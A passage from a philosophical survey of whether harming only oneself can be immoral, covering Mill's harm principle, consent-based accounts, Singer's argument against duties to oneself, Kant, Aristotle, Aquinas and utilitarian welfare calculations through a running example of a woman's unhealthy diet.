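Everyone who accepts the harm principle would let society stop the attacker. The walker endangers only himself, so on Mill's official wording society should leave him alone. But Mill says that someone may hold him back long enough to warn him, by force if necessary, and that he may then cross if he still wants to. Many commentators treat this as an exception to the principle. Saunders treats it as an ordinary application, because the walker cannot consent to a danger he does not know about. Saunders explains Mill's refusal to enforce slavery contracts in a similar way.

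If this is right, the line between protected and unprotected conduct runs between the table's two columns, not its rows. Whether an action affects other people still matters, but only because it determines whose consent is needed. Ann needs only her own consent, while each boxer also needs his opponent's. Saunders considers this simpler than Mill's account, in which conduct can be protected in either of two unrelated ways. It also avoids the old objection that no conduct affects the agent alone.

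Mill did not state his principle like this, so Saunders has to explain why. He points to Mill's essay on Bentham, which defends exaggeration in writing meant to make people feel a truth as well as see it. Mill believed Victorian society interfered far too much, and may have stated the case for liberty more absolutely than he meant it. This is a reasonable guess, but Mill never said he had exaggerated in *On Liberty*.

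Joel Feinberg, as Saunders notes, thought that talk of consenting to one's own actions was metaphorical. Saunders answers that such talk sounds odd only because everyone takes it for granted that people accept the consequences they foresee, so nobody asks Ann, for example, whether she agrees to eat her own lunch.

A more serious difficulty is that agreeing to an action may not mean agreeing to its consequences. Saunders cites Onora O'Neill's argument that a person can consent to one thing without consenting to another that it causes or entails, because consent depends on how they understand what they are agreeing to. Saunders suggests that consent may at least extend to consequences the person knows will follow. That would cover the risk that Ann's doctor has explained to her, but perhaps not a rare complication that neither of them has heard of.

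Saunders leaves open whether the principle should cover benefits. A narrow version lets society intervene only to prevent harm without consent. A wide version lets it intervene whenever someone affects another person's interests without consent, even for the better. If a neighbour repaints your shabby fence while you are away and raises the value of your house, only the wide version would let the law stop him. The wide version gives people the same control over benefits as over harms, and Saunders finds it puzzling that a person should have discretion over one and not the other. Neither version covers the uninvited nap if it affects none of your interests.

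Saunders's principle concerns interference and is easier to accept than C. Grabbing the walker is reasonable, but nobody would call him immoral for stepping onto a bridge he believed to be sound. C does not imply that he acted immorally, but it does not rule this out either, since he risks a harm to which he has not consented. A defender of C needs another reason to hold that he did nothing immoral, such as his ignorance. H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) implies that he did nothing immoral, without any further reason.

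### Doing to oneself what one may not do to others

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt begin *Wronging Oneself* with a man who rides off on a neighbour's bicycle without asking. Later he pinches the neighbour's arm, pours hot coffee into his mouth, takes money from his wallet and answers some of his private emails. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt then reveal that the neighbour is the man himself, so there is nothing to complain about.

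*What We Owe to Ourselves* (Muñoz 2019) quotes examples from Michael Stocker (1976) and Michael Slote (1984) that contrast harming oneself with harming someone else. In Stocker's example, Nick puts his hand in a fire and badly hurts himself. Stocker thinks that Nick does nothing wrong, but that he would if he put someone else's hand in the fire. Slote observes that one may not cut up another person to provide organs for five patients, but that there is no immediate moral bar to cutting oneself up for the same purpose.

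The usual explanation for the contrast is that people have rights against each other but not against themselves, or at least not the same rights. Philosophers call this self-other asymmetry. The alternative, self-other symmetry, is that a person has the same basic rights against herself as against anyone else, but normally waives them when she decides to do something to herself. Stocker and Slote both considered consent as an explanation and rejected it. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think they rejected it too soon.

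A right, on this view, is the other side of a duty. Ann has a right that her neighbour not pinch her if and only if he has a duty to her not to pinch her. She can normally waive this right.

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt first argue that a proper test of asymmetry needs a "minimal pair", meaning two cases that differ only in whether the agent acts on herself or on someone else. The harm must be the same in both, and so must the willingness of the person who suffers it. Suppose you are severely allergic to lavender and your friend is not. She wrongs you if she knowingly sprays lavender oil as you walk past, but wrongs nobody if she sprays it in her own room. These two cases don't prove asymmetry, because the difference comes from your allergy rather than from whether she acts on herself or on someone else.

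A man who pinches your arm without warning violates your right, but he violates no right by pinching his own. The two cases also differ in consent, because you were unwilling and he was not. If you had agreed to the pinch, it might still be pointless, but it would no longer violate your right, and the contrast with pinching himself would disappear. Slote had seen that the freedom to harm oneself might turn out to be "derivative from and justifiable in terms of the moral importance of consent".

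A person cannot jump ahead of herself in a queue or eavesdrop on her own monologue. Aristotle took similar examples to show that nobody can treat himself unjustly. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt draw the weaker conclusion that some wrongs are impossible to do to oneself. Symmetry applies only to acts that a person can do both to herself and to others. She can read her own diary, for instance, but this does not wrong her because she is not an unwilling target.

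Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt use the same method on another of Slote's cases. Slote says that a person may endure a great pain to spare you a small one, but may not leave you in great pain to spare himself a small one. He mentions that you would presumably not consent. They reply that this is why the cases are not a minimal pair, since the person in great pain suffers it willingly only in the first case.

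These replies show that the examples do not establish asymmetry, but the replies do not establish symmetry either. Someone who thinks that people have no rights against themselves can accept every verdict about the pinches. On her view, pinching yourself violates no right because you have none against yourself, and pinching a willing friend violates no right because he waived his. To tell the two views apart, we need a case in which someone harms herself without validly choosing to. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt think that a person who carelessly sets off her own allergy wrongs herself, but many people would say that she has only been careless.

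### How to waive a right without saying anything

Even in ordinary cases, it is hard to see how people waive rights against themselves, as symmetry requires. If you have a right that nobody pour hot coffee into your mouth, symmetry implies that you also hold it against yourself and must somehow waive it whenever you drink a cup. People usually consent to what others do by nodding, signing a form or saying "go ahead", but Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt point out that a barista would be concerned if a customer gave himself permission aloud before drinking.

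How serious this is depends on what consent is. On mental-state theories, consent is a state of mind. Heidi Hurd identifies it with an intention, and Larry Alexander with a disposition not to object. On these theories, if you wanted a friend to see your flat but never invited her, you could still have consented to her going in, and the coffee drinker consents simply by intending to drink.

Behavioural theories hold that consent must be expressed in a way others can observe, though a knowing nod may be enough. Some also require inner willingness. Tom Dougherty argues that consent must be communicated at least when the stakes are high. Hobbes's phrase "signified to the doer" suggests a behavioural view. If such a view is correct, someone who silently drinks her coffee has not consented to anything. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt find behavioural theories attractive, so they do not rely on the easy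 answer that mental-state theories would allow.

Their solution is that consent is not the only way to waive a right. Suppose you and a friend decide together that she will look after your house while you are abroad. She does not violate your rights by going in, because you were party to the decision. Or suppose everyone in a village decides that quiet hours will begin at ten. Nobody can then complain that a party which ended at nine violated their right to quiet. These examples suggest what Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt call the Decision Principle:

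If B has a right that A not do X, and A and B decide that A will do X, their decision waives B's right.

The principle gives one way of waiving a right and allows for others. It applies to the coffee because A and B can be the same person. When you decide to drink the coffee, you both pour it and swallow it, so everyone involved takes part in the decision.

As it stands, the principle is too generous. If A forced B to agree, or lied to him about what X involved, their decision should not cost B his right. Some rights may also be impossible to waive. A third problem, which Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt take from Margaret Gilbert, is that A and B might each decide that A will do X without deciding it together. Imagine that a man privately resolves to let his neighbour borrow his ladder, while the neighbour, who knows nothing of this, resolves to take it. Their decisions match, but on Gilbert's view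 separate decisions like these do not waive the right. The corrected principle, called Unity, deals with all three problems:

Suppose B has a waivable right that A not do X. If A and B make a valid and unified decision that A will do X, their decision waives B's right.

Unity explains how the coffee drinker silently waives her right, but it also seems to imply that two people need not express consent if they have made a valid and unified decision that one will do something to the other's body. That may sound alarming, particularly for sex, but Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt reply that legal scholars have independently reached a similar conclusion. John Gardner compares good sex to a tango, in which partners respond to each other's movements without asking permission before each turn, because they are doing something together. This view does not permit one person to act on a guess about what another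 secretly wants.

The comparison also shows why one's own case is easier. Dancers have to achieve unity by paying attention to each other, and they can fail, while a person acting alone has it automatically. The same principle applies to both cases, and one person merely satisfies it with less effort. This answers the possible objection that the self has become special again.

Muñoz says he often hears a different objection in conversation, that consent takes two people, one to give it and one to accept it. He is willing to reserve the word "consent" for dealings between people, as long as a decision can play the same role. He thinks a decision involves more than consent, because consent is only one contribution to a joint decision, while a person who decides alone settles the whole matter.

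A right against yourself is still strange, because it vanishes whenever you are about to violate it. If someone offers you 500 dollars to poke yourself in the eye, your right that nobody poke it gives you no reason to refuse, because taking the offer would waive the right. Muñoz accepts this but argues that the right can still justify not doing something. Suppose a stranger needs one of your kidneys more than you do. Giving it would be admirable, but you may keep it, and Muñoz thinks this is because you have a right against yourself that you not remove it. You can use that right to justify keeping the kidney, or waive it and donate. Critics of duties to oneself, most notably Marcus Singer, doubt that anything a person can cancel at will could be a duty.

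### Is the self simply special?

Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt give three theoretical reasons for preferring symmetry. Its predictions are easy to test, because if doing something to another person wrongs them, doing it to oneself should wrong oneself, other things being equal, and vice versa. It is principled, because it uses the same rules about decisions and consent that apply between people to explain why most self-harm is innocent. It is also parsimonious, because although it recognizes more rights than its rival, it does not need a basic distinction between oneself and everyone else.

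Slote accepts the distinction between immoral and imprudent acts and holds that it has no deeper explanation. He finds it intuitive, but he sees that it fits badly with other common beliefs about obligation. Most people think that they owe more to their own children than to their neighbours, and more to their neighbours than to strangers abroad. If obligation grows stronger with closeness, as it seems to, a person should owe most to herself. Yet according to common sense, as Slote describes it, she has no direct obligation to look after her own interests. Slote admits the "difficulty of motivating" this exception.

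Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt compare Slote's exemption to a theory on which nobody has rights against the singer Justin Bieber, simply because he is Justin Bieber. The comparison is a little unfair, because an exemption for Bieber favours one man, while Slote's applies to everyone equally, each in relation to themselves. Moral rules often treat relationships as important, and a person's relationship to herself is at least unusual. But that doesn't explain why the relationship should cancel a right. Consent offers an explanation, and Slote has no alternative. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt allow that someone may yet find a more principled version of asymmetry.

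The other two advantages carry less weight. Clear predictions favour a theory only if they are true. Those that distinguish symmetry from its rivals concern careless or confused self-harm, about which people's judgements are less firm than they are about pinches. The charge of extravagance is also hard to assess, because it depends on whether one minds having rights against oneself even in everyday acts such as brushing one's teeth.

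### What the consent view implies about Ann

On the symmetric view, Ann has a right against everyone, including herself, that they not damage her heart. She waives this right by choosing to eat as she does, because her choice is valid and, since nobody else is involved, unified. If she hired a cook to prepare the same meals, the cook would not wrong her either.

Ann may eat some biscuits spontaneously, meaning intentionally but without having decided to beforehand. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt suggest that Unity could be revised so that people also waive their rights by validly and intentionally doing something. This would cover a biscuit she takes because she feels like one, but less clearly a packet she finishes in front of the television without noticing.

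Even if Ann does not wrong herself, she may be acting badly in some other way. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt say that a person should not pinch himself for no reason, although doing so violates no right. Their theory is about rights, so it implies C only if every immoral act wrongs somebody. Critics who believe that morality covers the whole conduct of a life would deny this, and could accept Unity without changing their minds about Ann.

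The consent view also gives Ann a weaker defence than the harm-to-others view, because the defence holds only if her choice is valid, though the choice need not be wise. If she had paid no attention to her doctor, she might not have waived the right, and might even be to blame for harming herself. Saunders notes that supporters of regulating unhealthy food can argue that many people do not properly understand its long-term harms, and that poor information, advertising and social pressure distort their choices. So Ann's neighbour might eat the same food, at the same risk to his health, without having waived his right.

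## The view that people owe duties to themselves

Someone who believes in duties to oneself can agree that Ann's diet harms nobody else and that she has accepted the risk, and still think she is wronging herself. On this view she matters as much as her neighbour does. She may not ruin his health or degrade him, and it would be odd if she were free to do either to herself just because she is the one affected. Timmermann thinks ordinary speech supports this view. People talk of letting themselves down, and they blame or forgive themselves for things that affected nobody else. He adds that this self-blame is more than a charge of imprudence. If he is right, H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) is false. C (an act is immoral only if it harms or intrudes on someone without their valid consent) is also false if a person can wrong herself willingly.

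### Self-care and self-respect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the traditional examples of duties to oneself into duties of self-care and duties of self-respect. Self-care means promoting one's own interests, for instance by looking after one's health or pursuing one's ambitions. Self-respect means treating oneself with dignity, whether or not this serves one's interests. The two can conflict. A man in debt who takes a well-paid job letting drunken customers humiliate him on stage looks after himself, but he may also degrade himself.

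Many philosophers accept only one of the two kinds of duty to oneself. Utilitarians, who think morality concerns only well-being, can accept at most duties of self-care. Kant says in his lectures that duties to oneself have "nothing to do with well-being". His example there, which Timmermann quotes, is a drunkard he disapproves of even though the man hurts nobody else and has too strong a constitution to be hurt by drinking.

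Kant also denies that people have a duty to promote their own happiness, because "this happens unavoidably". Kahn argues in *Kant and the duty to promote one's own happiness* that Kant should have accepted such a duty. Kant's reason looks weak, because even if people can't stop wanting to be happy, they often do things that make them less happy.

Timmermann thinks servility is the clearest breach of a duty to oneself. The American philosopher Thomas Hill describes a Deferential Wife who devotes herself to her husband because she believes a woman's proper role is to serve her family. She may be content, and her family benefits. Hill thinks something is still morally wrong, because she does not appreciate her own rights. Timmermann points out that servility can be in a person's long-term interest, so the objection to it cannot be that it is imprudent. A servile person does not wrong the people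 he flatters, either.

Hill's case of a man who joins in when others laugh at his own deeply held convictions is a better example than his case of the wife, since those who taught her that she may not refuse seem more at fault than she is. Timmermann says that the man's behaviour makes us cringe, and that the judgement that he ought not to behave this way is as much a moral judgement as any other. But cringing at an act does not show that it is immoral, since people also cringe at bad singing. Mill could say that the man shows low taste and deserves contempt, without agreeing that he ought to feel guilty.

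### Kant's grounds

Kant holds that people have dignity because they can reason and set ends of their own. He calls this capacity humanity, and he thinks nobody may treat it merely as a means, in someone else or in herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant on What We Owe to Ourselves* sets out his long list of duties to oneself. He thinks people must develop their talents and be honest about their own worth. They must not kill or mutilate themselves, be miserly or servile, or eat or drink too much.

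Kant accepts that someone who commits suicide may wrong a spouse, children or fellow citizens. But he believes she would also wrong herself, by disposing of herself as a mere means to an end such as escaping pain. David Velleman has defended a similar idea more recently, arguing that each person has a value she must live up to and may not trade for enjoyment. Frances Kamm would reply that someone in unbearable pain should be free to "decline the honor of being a person".

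Paul Schofield, who defends duties to oneself, makes a different criticism. He thinks Velleman treats this value as something merely located in a person. If so, the duty to respect it concerns that person but is not owed to her. The criticism also seems to apply to Kant. If what Ann must respect is humanity, she looks more like someone guarding a precious thing than like someone with a complaint against herself.

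Some of Kant's applications of the idea of duties to oneself have few defenders today. He calls selling a tooth for transplant "partially murdering oneself", and thinks even cutting one's hair to sell it is "not altogether free from blame", though he allows amputation of a diseased organ. The encyclopedia objects that people also use their bodies when they sell their labour, sometimes in unnatural ways, as when a nurse takes caffeine pills to get through a night shift. It also notes that many of Kant's arguments rely on what nature intended and not on respect for people's choices. Timmermann concedes that Kant's views on sex reflect eighteenth-century prejudice, but replies that bad examples do not discredit that idea.

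Timmermann draws another argument from Kant's requirement that people act only on principles they could will as universal laws, which he takes to cover all times as well as all people. A smoker may reasonably think that the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs the tiny risk, but he cannot will that he always act on this principle, because doing so would destroy him. Ann could reason in the same way about each meal. But the argument applies best to someone who has not considered the total harm. If a smoker has considered the whole habit and still prefers it to a longer life, he is not making an exception for himself "just this once", and it is hard to see why he could not will that he always act this way. Ann seems to be like him, because she knows what her diet will probably do to her.

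Kant claims that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all. Timmermann explains that, for Kant, a moral demand binds a person only through her own reason, so in every duty she also answers to herself. A shopkeeper owes his customers the correct change, and he owes it to himself to give it because it is right, not merely because honesty is good for business. This would show that every duty is partly owed to oneself, but not that anyone has a particular duty to look after her health. Timmermann does not base his case on this argument.

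### Singer's argument

In 1959 the American philosopher Marcus Singer argued that a duty to oneself, taken literally, is a contradiction. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, calls his argument the key test for any theory of such duties. It has three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and release A from the duty.
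3. Nobody can release herself from a duty.

It follows that nobody has a duty to herself.

Suppose a friend buys you a coffee and you owe her five dollars. She has a right to the money and can cancel the debt, but you cannot cancel it yourself, which is part of what makes it a debt. Now suppose you owe the five dollars to yourself. By premise 1, you have a right against yourself that you pay, and by premise 2, you can give up that right. You can therefore cancel the debt whenever you like, so it does not seem to be a debt, and premise 3 says that such a release is impossible.

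Hobbes had reasoned similarly that laws do not bind a sovereign, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and "he is free, that can be free when he will". In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant wrote that if the person who imposes a duty is also the person bound by it, he could always release himself, and the idea of a duty to oneself would contradict itself. Kant thought he could solve this problem, but Singer thought it had no solution.

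### Is talk of duties to oneself a metaphor?

People say things like "you owe it to yourself to take a holiday". Singer regards this as a metaphor, meaning that you have every right to take a holiday and would be foolish not to. Similarly, someone who promises herself to give up chocolate is expressing her determination to do it. Wick (1960), in *More About Duties to Oneself*, quotes Singer's conclusion that so-called duties to oneself are either not moral duties or not duties to oneself.

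Anita Allen, who argues that people owe it to themselves to protect their own privacy, asks, "why suppose we do not mean exactly what we say?" She thinks a moral theory should explain the way people talk about morality instead of explaining it away. Her argument is not decisive, because people also say they owe themselves a drink, and few think they would do wrong by going without. Singer's translation fits both the drink and the holiday well.

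Singer's translation works less well for servility. Suppose a clerk flatters a bullying manager for years and wins a promotion by it. His sister tells him that he owes it to himself to stop. On that translation, she means that he has a right to stop and would be foolish not to, but he might be foolish to stop, and she may know it. The encyclopedia mentions another difficulty. Singer thinks that duties entail rights, so if "duty to oneself" is a harmless metaphor, "right against oneself" ought to be one too, yet nobody talks that way.

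Singer could still say that the clerk does wrong without wronging himself, by breaching a duty he owes to nobody. So even if Singer's argument succeeds, it does not establish H or C.

### Duties that nobody can waive

Most defenders of duties to oneself accept that people cannot release themselves from these duties, and deny that the duties come with rights that could be waived. Kantians usually base this on Kant's distinction between juridical duties, which others can enforce, and duties that also require the right motive. If you refuse to pay a debt, your creditor can sue you for the money or cancel the debt, but she cannot demand that you pay out of love for her. You also have a duty to care about your neighbours because they matter, and they cannot cancel it, since they cannot stop mattering at will. Kantians place duties to oneself in this second group. On their view, Ann cannot release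 herself from her duty by deciding to finish the packet, because she would still matter.

Alison Hills uses the same distinction to defend a duty to promote one's own well-being, which Kant rejected. Schofield has a different reason for thinking that a person cannot now waive some of her duties to herself, which is that she owes them to herself at a later time.

Muñoz doubts that a duty without a right is a duty at all. He says duties differ from ordinary good reasons because people may demand that others fulfil them and may sometimes use force. You may stop someone who is about to hit you, for example, but nobody may force you to brush your teeth. A duty that nobody can enforce or waive seems to him more like moral advice, and he thinks that calling it a duty concedes most of what Singer wanted.

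This is a good objection to the claim that Ann owes herself something in the way she might owe Ruth money, but a weaker one to the claim that she acts immorally. People can be blameworthy for ingratitude or coldness, though nobody may force them to be grateful or warm. So an act can warrant blame or guilt even if no one has a right that the agent act differently. But if Ann has no right against herself, Kantians need another explanation of why her duty is owed to her and not merely about her.

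Another reply to Singer is that people cannot release others from duties as freely as he assumes. Timmermann asks whether you could relieve someone of the duty not to mutilate or enslave you just by saying so. If you have a duty not to mutilate yourself, you may not be entitled to let someone else do it either. Timmermann concludes that Singer begs the question, because whether a person can release herself depends on whether she has duties that forbid it.

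강 (2025), in *자기에 대한 의무의 성립 가능성*, a Korean article on whether duties to oneself are possible, uses an exam to make a similar point. Cheolsu is both invigilator and candidate. As invigilator he must forbid cheating, and sitting the exam himself does not give him the power to permit it. So a person who fills both roles need not be free to do as he likes. But the exam rules do not come from Cheolsu, and defenders of duties to oneself have to say what takes the place of such rules when Ann is alone in her kitchen. 강 suggests that humanity does, so a release from a duty is legitimate only if it respects the humanity of the person who grants it.

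Kant's own solution was to distinguish two selves: the reason that makes the law and the part of a person that chooses and must obey it. The self that imposes the duty is then not quite the same as the one bound by it. 강 finds two problems with this. First, if lawgiving reason imposes duties to oneself, it also imposes duties to others, which blurs the difference between the two kinds of duty. Second, if the self that must obey is merely part of nature, it is not free, so it is unclear how it can have duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself* questions whether two selves are needed, since a person can pinch herself without being two people.

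Muñoz defends waivable duties but does not rule out unwaivable ones. He thinks you would wrong him by torturing him for fun, even if he consented, and he sees no reason why there could not be a similar limit on what people may do to themselves. He admits he has no theory of why some duties are too important to waive. Without one, it is hard to say whether Ann's health is important enough to give her a duty she cannot waive.

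### Duties that bind until waived

The remaining possibility is that people can release themselves from real duties. G. A. Cohen, a political philosopher, rejected Hobbes's argument about the sovereign. He argued that if a sovereign makes a law that applies to everyone, including himself, it binds him until he repeals it, even though his power to repeal it means he cannot complain of being unfree. Muñoz says the same about duties to oneself. A student who has enrolled on a course has a duty to attend, even though she could end it by signing a form.

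Muñoz also tests Hobbes's remark in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If ◊p means that p is permissible, the remark becomes:

◊◊p → ◊p

The formula means that an act is already permissible if it is permissible to make it so, which is not true in general. Suppose you want to ride your neighbour Carol's bicycle. You may ask her, and she would say yes, but you may not ride it until you have asked and she has agreed. The idea of releasing oneself from a duty therefore involves no logical contradiction.

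Muñoz takes another version of Singer's worry more seriously. Duties are supposed to give people reasons to fulfil them, and he accepts that easily waived duties to oneself do not, as in the case of the 500 dollars for a poke in the eye. He replies that some ordinary duties are similar. If you promised a friend a lift from the airport and know she would happily let you off, you still owe her the lift, but he thinks the promise gives you no reason to drive there instead of ringing to ask her to release you.

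He explains both cases with a principle he calls Stability: the force of a reason not to do an act cannot depend on your not doing it. A duty that disappears as soon as you decide to break it fails this test, so it is a duty but not a reason.

Schofield objects that a duty to oneself does not constrain a person who can waive it. He compares her to a detainee who has the keys to her handcuffs. Such duties "bind" in name only, and he sees "no reason why we cannot simply deny altogether that they are duties".

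In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab agrees with Schofield that a real duty must give a reason, and argues that Muñoz gives up too much. Blaming someone for what she did makes sense only if she had conclusive reason not to do it. Schaab imagines Francis, a painter who has just finished his masterpiece. His brother George ridicules it, and Francis, who has always wanted George's approval, destroys it and then blames himself. His self-blame makes no sense if destroying the painting released him from any duty to keep it and that duty never gave him a reason to keep it.

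Muñoz can reply, as in the kidney case, that a waivable right against oneself still justifies refusing a sacrifice. Schaab imagines that Amanda could save a stranger by crushing her own arm. Amanda refuses, appealing to her right not to have it crushed. But on Muñoz's account, she has that right only because she is unwilling to waive it. Schaab objects that this defence is circular, because Amanda justifies her unwillingness by a right that depends on it.

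### The philosopher and the athlete

Schaab answers that releasing oneself from a duty is harder than Muñoz and Schofield suppose. A person occupies several standpoints at once, such as philosopher and athlete, each with its own interests. As an athlete, she might legitimately demand that she go to the gym. If she skips the gym to finish a paper, she may be deciding as a philosopher, and as a philosopher she has no authority to waive what she owes herself as an athlete. In another example, a man owes it to himself as a philosopher to work on a paper but would rather play video games. His wish to play cannot release him, because it is not a reason he has as a philosopher. Yuliya Kanygina also makes release harder by requiring that it be autonomous.

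If Schaab is right, the handcuffs are a poor comparison, because the keys are not always within reach. Schaab also questions what Muñoz says about the airport. The promise lapses if you ring your friend and she releases you, but not if you fail to turn up. So its force depends on whether you seek release, not on whether you keep it. The promise can pass the test of Stability and still give you a reason to go.

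Schaab also offers a positive argument, aimed at people who accept Schofield's view that someone can owe duties to herself at a later time. Suppose a man will wish in two months that he had worked on his paper today, and that this gives him a duty now, which only his later self could waive. If his later self could travel back and release him, the duty would still bind him until that happened, just as a promise to a friend does. The same would be true if the later self sent the release by telepathy. Schaab then considers a man who is a philosopher and a gamer at the same time, and who can release himself only as a philosopher. Schaab thinks this case is similar enough to the earlier ones that if the duty binds him in those, it binds him here too.

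The argument will not persuade anyone who rejects its starting point. Its last step is also open to doubt. A man cannot speak today for himself in two months' time, but he can decide today how much being a philosopher matters to him compared with an evening off. If he thinks about both and chooses the evening off, he seems to have decided as a whole person, and it is unclear why one of his roles should override that decision. Schaab accepts that a person's standpoints often work as a team, and that many of these decisions therefore break no duty.

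Baehni (2023), in a review of Schofield's book *Duty to Self*, discusses a related worry about whether a person with several standpoints is still one person. Schofield answers that he is not dividing anyone into several selves, because he needs only the claim that one person can take up different perspectives. That seems a fair reply, but it also makes it harder to see why that person could not consider all the perspectives and settle the matter.

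### What the responses imply for Ann

If Singer is right, Ann breaks no duty to herself, and a friend who tells her she owes it to herself to eat better is only saying, with some emphasis, that she is being foolish.

Kant is less severe on Ann than his list of duties suggests. He condemns excessive eating and drinking because they leave a person unable to use her powers with skill and deliberation, not because they are bad for her. His objection would apply to a meal that left Ann in a stupor, but not to one that slowly damaged her arteries while she could still think clearly, at least until her illness began to affect her mind.

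A duty of self-care like the one Hills defends applies to Ann, and because she cannot waive it, her consent makes no difference. But if people must promote their own well-being, it is hard to see why the duty would cover only health. Someone who stayed in a safe job that made her miserable would also be acting immorally, and someone who stayed up too late watching a dull film would be acting slightly immorally. Defenders of this duty could say that only serious neglect is wrong, but they would need to explain why lesser imprudence is not.

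On Muñoz's account, Ann's choice to eat as she does releases her, which is consistent with C, but Schaab's account could lead to a different result. Suppose Ann is also a keen hill-walker, and as a walker she could demand of herself that she stay fit enough to climb. A craving for pastry is no reason for a walker to drop that demand, though a bad knee might be. If she let herself become too unfit to climb just because she liked pastry, she could be wronging herself, and guilt might be appropriate. This duty depends on her caring about the hills, so if she had never taken up walking, or anything else that required fitness, her diet would not breach a duty of this kind.

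## The view that morality covers the whole conduct of a life

Even if nobody can owe anything to herself, someone who harms only herself may still be acting immorally, because an act might be wrong without wronging anyone. Some philosophers believe this because they take morality to be about how to live, and how a person treats herself is part of how she lives. Others believe it because they think everyone's welfare matters equally, including one's own.

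### Intemperance as a vice

Aristotle thought ethics was about happiness, and according to *God, the Good, and Utilitarianism*, Christians agreed with him for centuries. He took happiness to be living and acting well over a whole life, which requires virtues such as courage, generosity and temperance. Temperance concerns the bodily pleasures, mainly those of food, drink and sex. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says a temperate person moderately desires pleasant things that are good for his health. He desires other pleasant things only if they do not damage his health, disgrace him or cost more than he can afford. Ann can afford her food, but her desire for it is not temperate on this account because the food is damaging her health.

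Aristotle thinks people deserve more reproach for intemperance than for cowardice, because fear upsets a person's nature and pleasure does not. In Book 7 he judges the intemperate person, who chooses excess and does not regret it, to be worse than someone who gives in to a craving against her own resolution. So if Ann eats as she does after calm reflection, Aristotle would consider her worse than a neighbour who breaks his diet every evening and is sorry afterwards. On the consent view, Ann is innocent because she chooses wholeheartedly, but Aristotle counts that against her.

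However, not everything Aristotle regards as a defect of character is immoral. He counts wit as a virtue, so a man who never jokes and takes offence at other people's jokes has a defect, but few people would say the man ought to feel guilty. "Moral virtue" is the usual translation of a Greek phrase that means excellence of character, which covers more than the traits people now call moral. One can agree with Aristotle that Ann has a bad trait and still ask whether it is more like cruelty or more like having no sense of humour. Mill thought that such faults deserve distaste but not moral condemnation, so he could accept much of what Aristotle says about her.

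In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that every deliberate act is morally good or bad. He accepts that some kinds of act, such as walking in a field, are neither. But anyone who chooses to walk in a field does so for some purpose and in some circumstances, and these either accord with reason or do not. Only things people do without deliberating, such as stroking their beards, fall outside morality.

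Aquinas considers someone gluttonous if he knowingly eats too much for pleasure, but not if he eats too much because he thinks he needs it. He considers gluttony a grave sin only in someone who would disobey God for the sake of food. Shouler (2007), in *Are There Moral Obligations to Oneself?*, notes that Aquinas also discussed why none of the Ten Commandments concerns sins against oneself. One of Aquinas's answers is that people still know by nature that they should love themselves, whereas sin has obscured their duty to love God and their neighbours.

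Aquinas assumes that acting against reason is always a moral fault. A man who knowingly pays too much for a watch because he can't be bothered to look elsewhere acts against reason, but most people would call him silly rather than sinful. Chinese philosophy has a similar dispute. *Morality vs. Prudence in Confucianism?* describes a critic who complains that Neo-Confucians divided all value into the moral and the immoral. The critic wants a third category, the non-moral, which would include the personal good that people pursue through prudence.

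### Counting one's own welfare

Utilitarians can also conclude that Ann acts wrongly, without appealing to her character. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), holds that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. Ann's own good counts too, so if she lowers her welfare and nobody else gains, she makes the world worse.

Suppose we measure Ann's welfare in each year of her life on a scale from 0 to 100, and her diet affects nobody else. If she keeps her present diet, she will live for another 20 years at a level of 70, a total of 1,400. On a healthier diet she would enjoy her meals less and live at a level of 66, but for 25 years, a total of 1,650. Her present diet therefore results in 250 fewer points of welfare. A utilitarian who thinks people should always do what produces the most welfare must conclude that she acts wrongly,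 and must count the loss as heavily as if she had inflicted it on a stranger.

The result depends on how much Ann likes the food. If it raised her welfare to 84, her 20 years would be worth 1,680 points, 30 more than the longer life, and she would be morally required to go on eating badly. The utilitarian must also consider other uses of her money. If the healthier diet costs extra, and the same money would bring strangers 400 points if given to charity, she ought to give it away and keep her present diet, because this does 150 points more good than spending it on her health.

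In 1959 Daniel Kading answered Singer's argument against duties to oneself by appealing to the idea that one's own welfare counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished two senses in which one person can have an obligation to another. Some obligations come from agreements, and Kading accepted that nobody has these to herself. Others come from the effects of our conduct on people's interests. He thought we have a moral obligation to "maximize goodness" even when that only means making ourselves happy.

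Ann cannot cancel an obligation of this kind by consenting to the loss, because the loss is just as large if she consents. But it is hard to see why the obligation is owed to her. Her health matters only because she happens to be the person she can benefit most. If she could do more good by cheering up her neighbour, she would have to do that instead and would have no grounds for complaint.

Shouler discusses a case from an article by N. Fotion in which counting oneself seems reasonable. Five hermits are in danger, and either three of them or the other two can survive. One of the three has to choose. If he may not count himself, there are two lives on each side and he has no moral guidance, but an outsider would surely tell him to save the three. The case suggests that a person may weigh her own interests against other people's, but it does not show that she must promote her own interests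 when nobody else is involved.

If everyone's welfare counts equally, people can act wrongly by being too generous. Suppose you give up 10 points so that a stranger can gain 8. The total falls by 2, so a strict utilitarian must say you did wrong. Finlay (2007), in *Too Much Morality*, finds such conclusions absurd. He imagines someone in a crowded, burning building who holds back from the exit so that others can escape. Some people might think this foolish, but Finlay says that calling it immoral conflicts with our ordinary understanding of the word. Ogien (2008), in *Self-Other Asymmetry*, points out that counting everyone's welfare equally also fits badly with the harm principle, which treats harm to oneself and harm to others differently.

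Utilitarians can reply that blaming people is an act with good or bad effects, and that blaming generous people would do more harm than good. On this view, an act can be wrong even though nobody should blame the agent. If Ann's diet is wrong only in this sense, a defender of H (an act is immoral only if it harms others) can agree. Finlay's objection is weaker against Aristotle, who says in Book 9 that a good man will die for his friends if he must, and does not ask him to weigh the gains and losses first.

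### Baier and Finlay on the limits of morality

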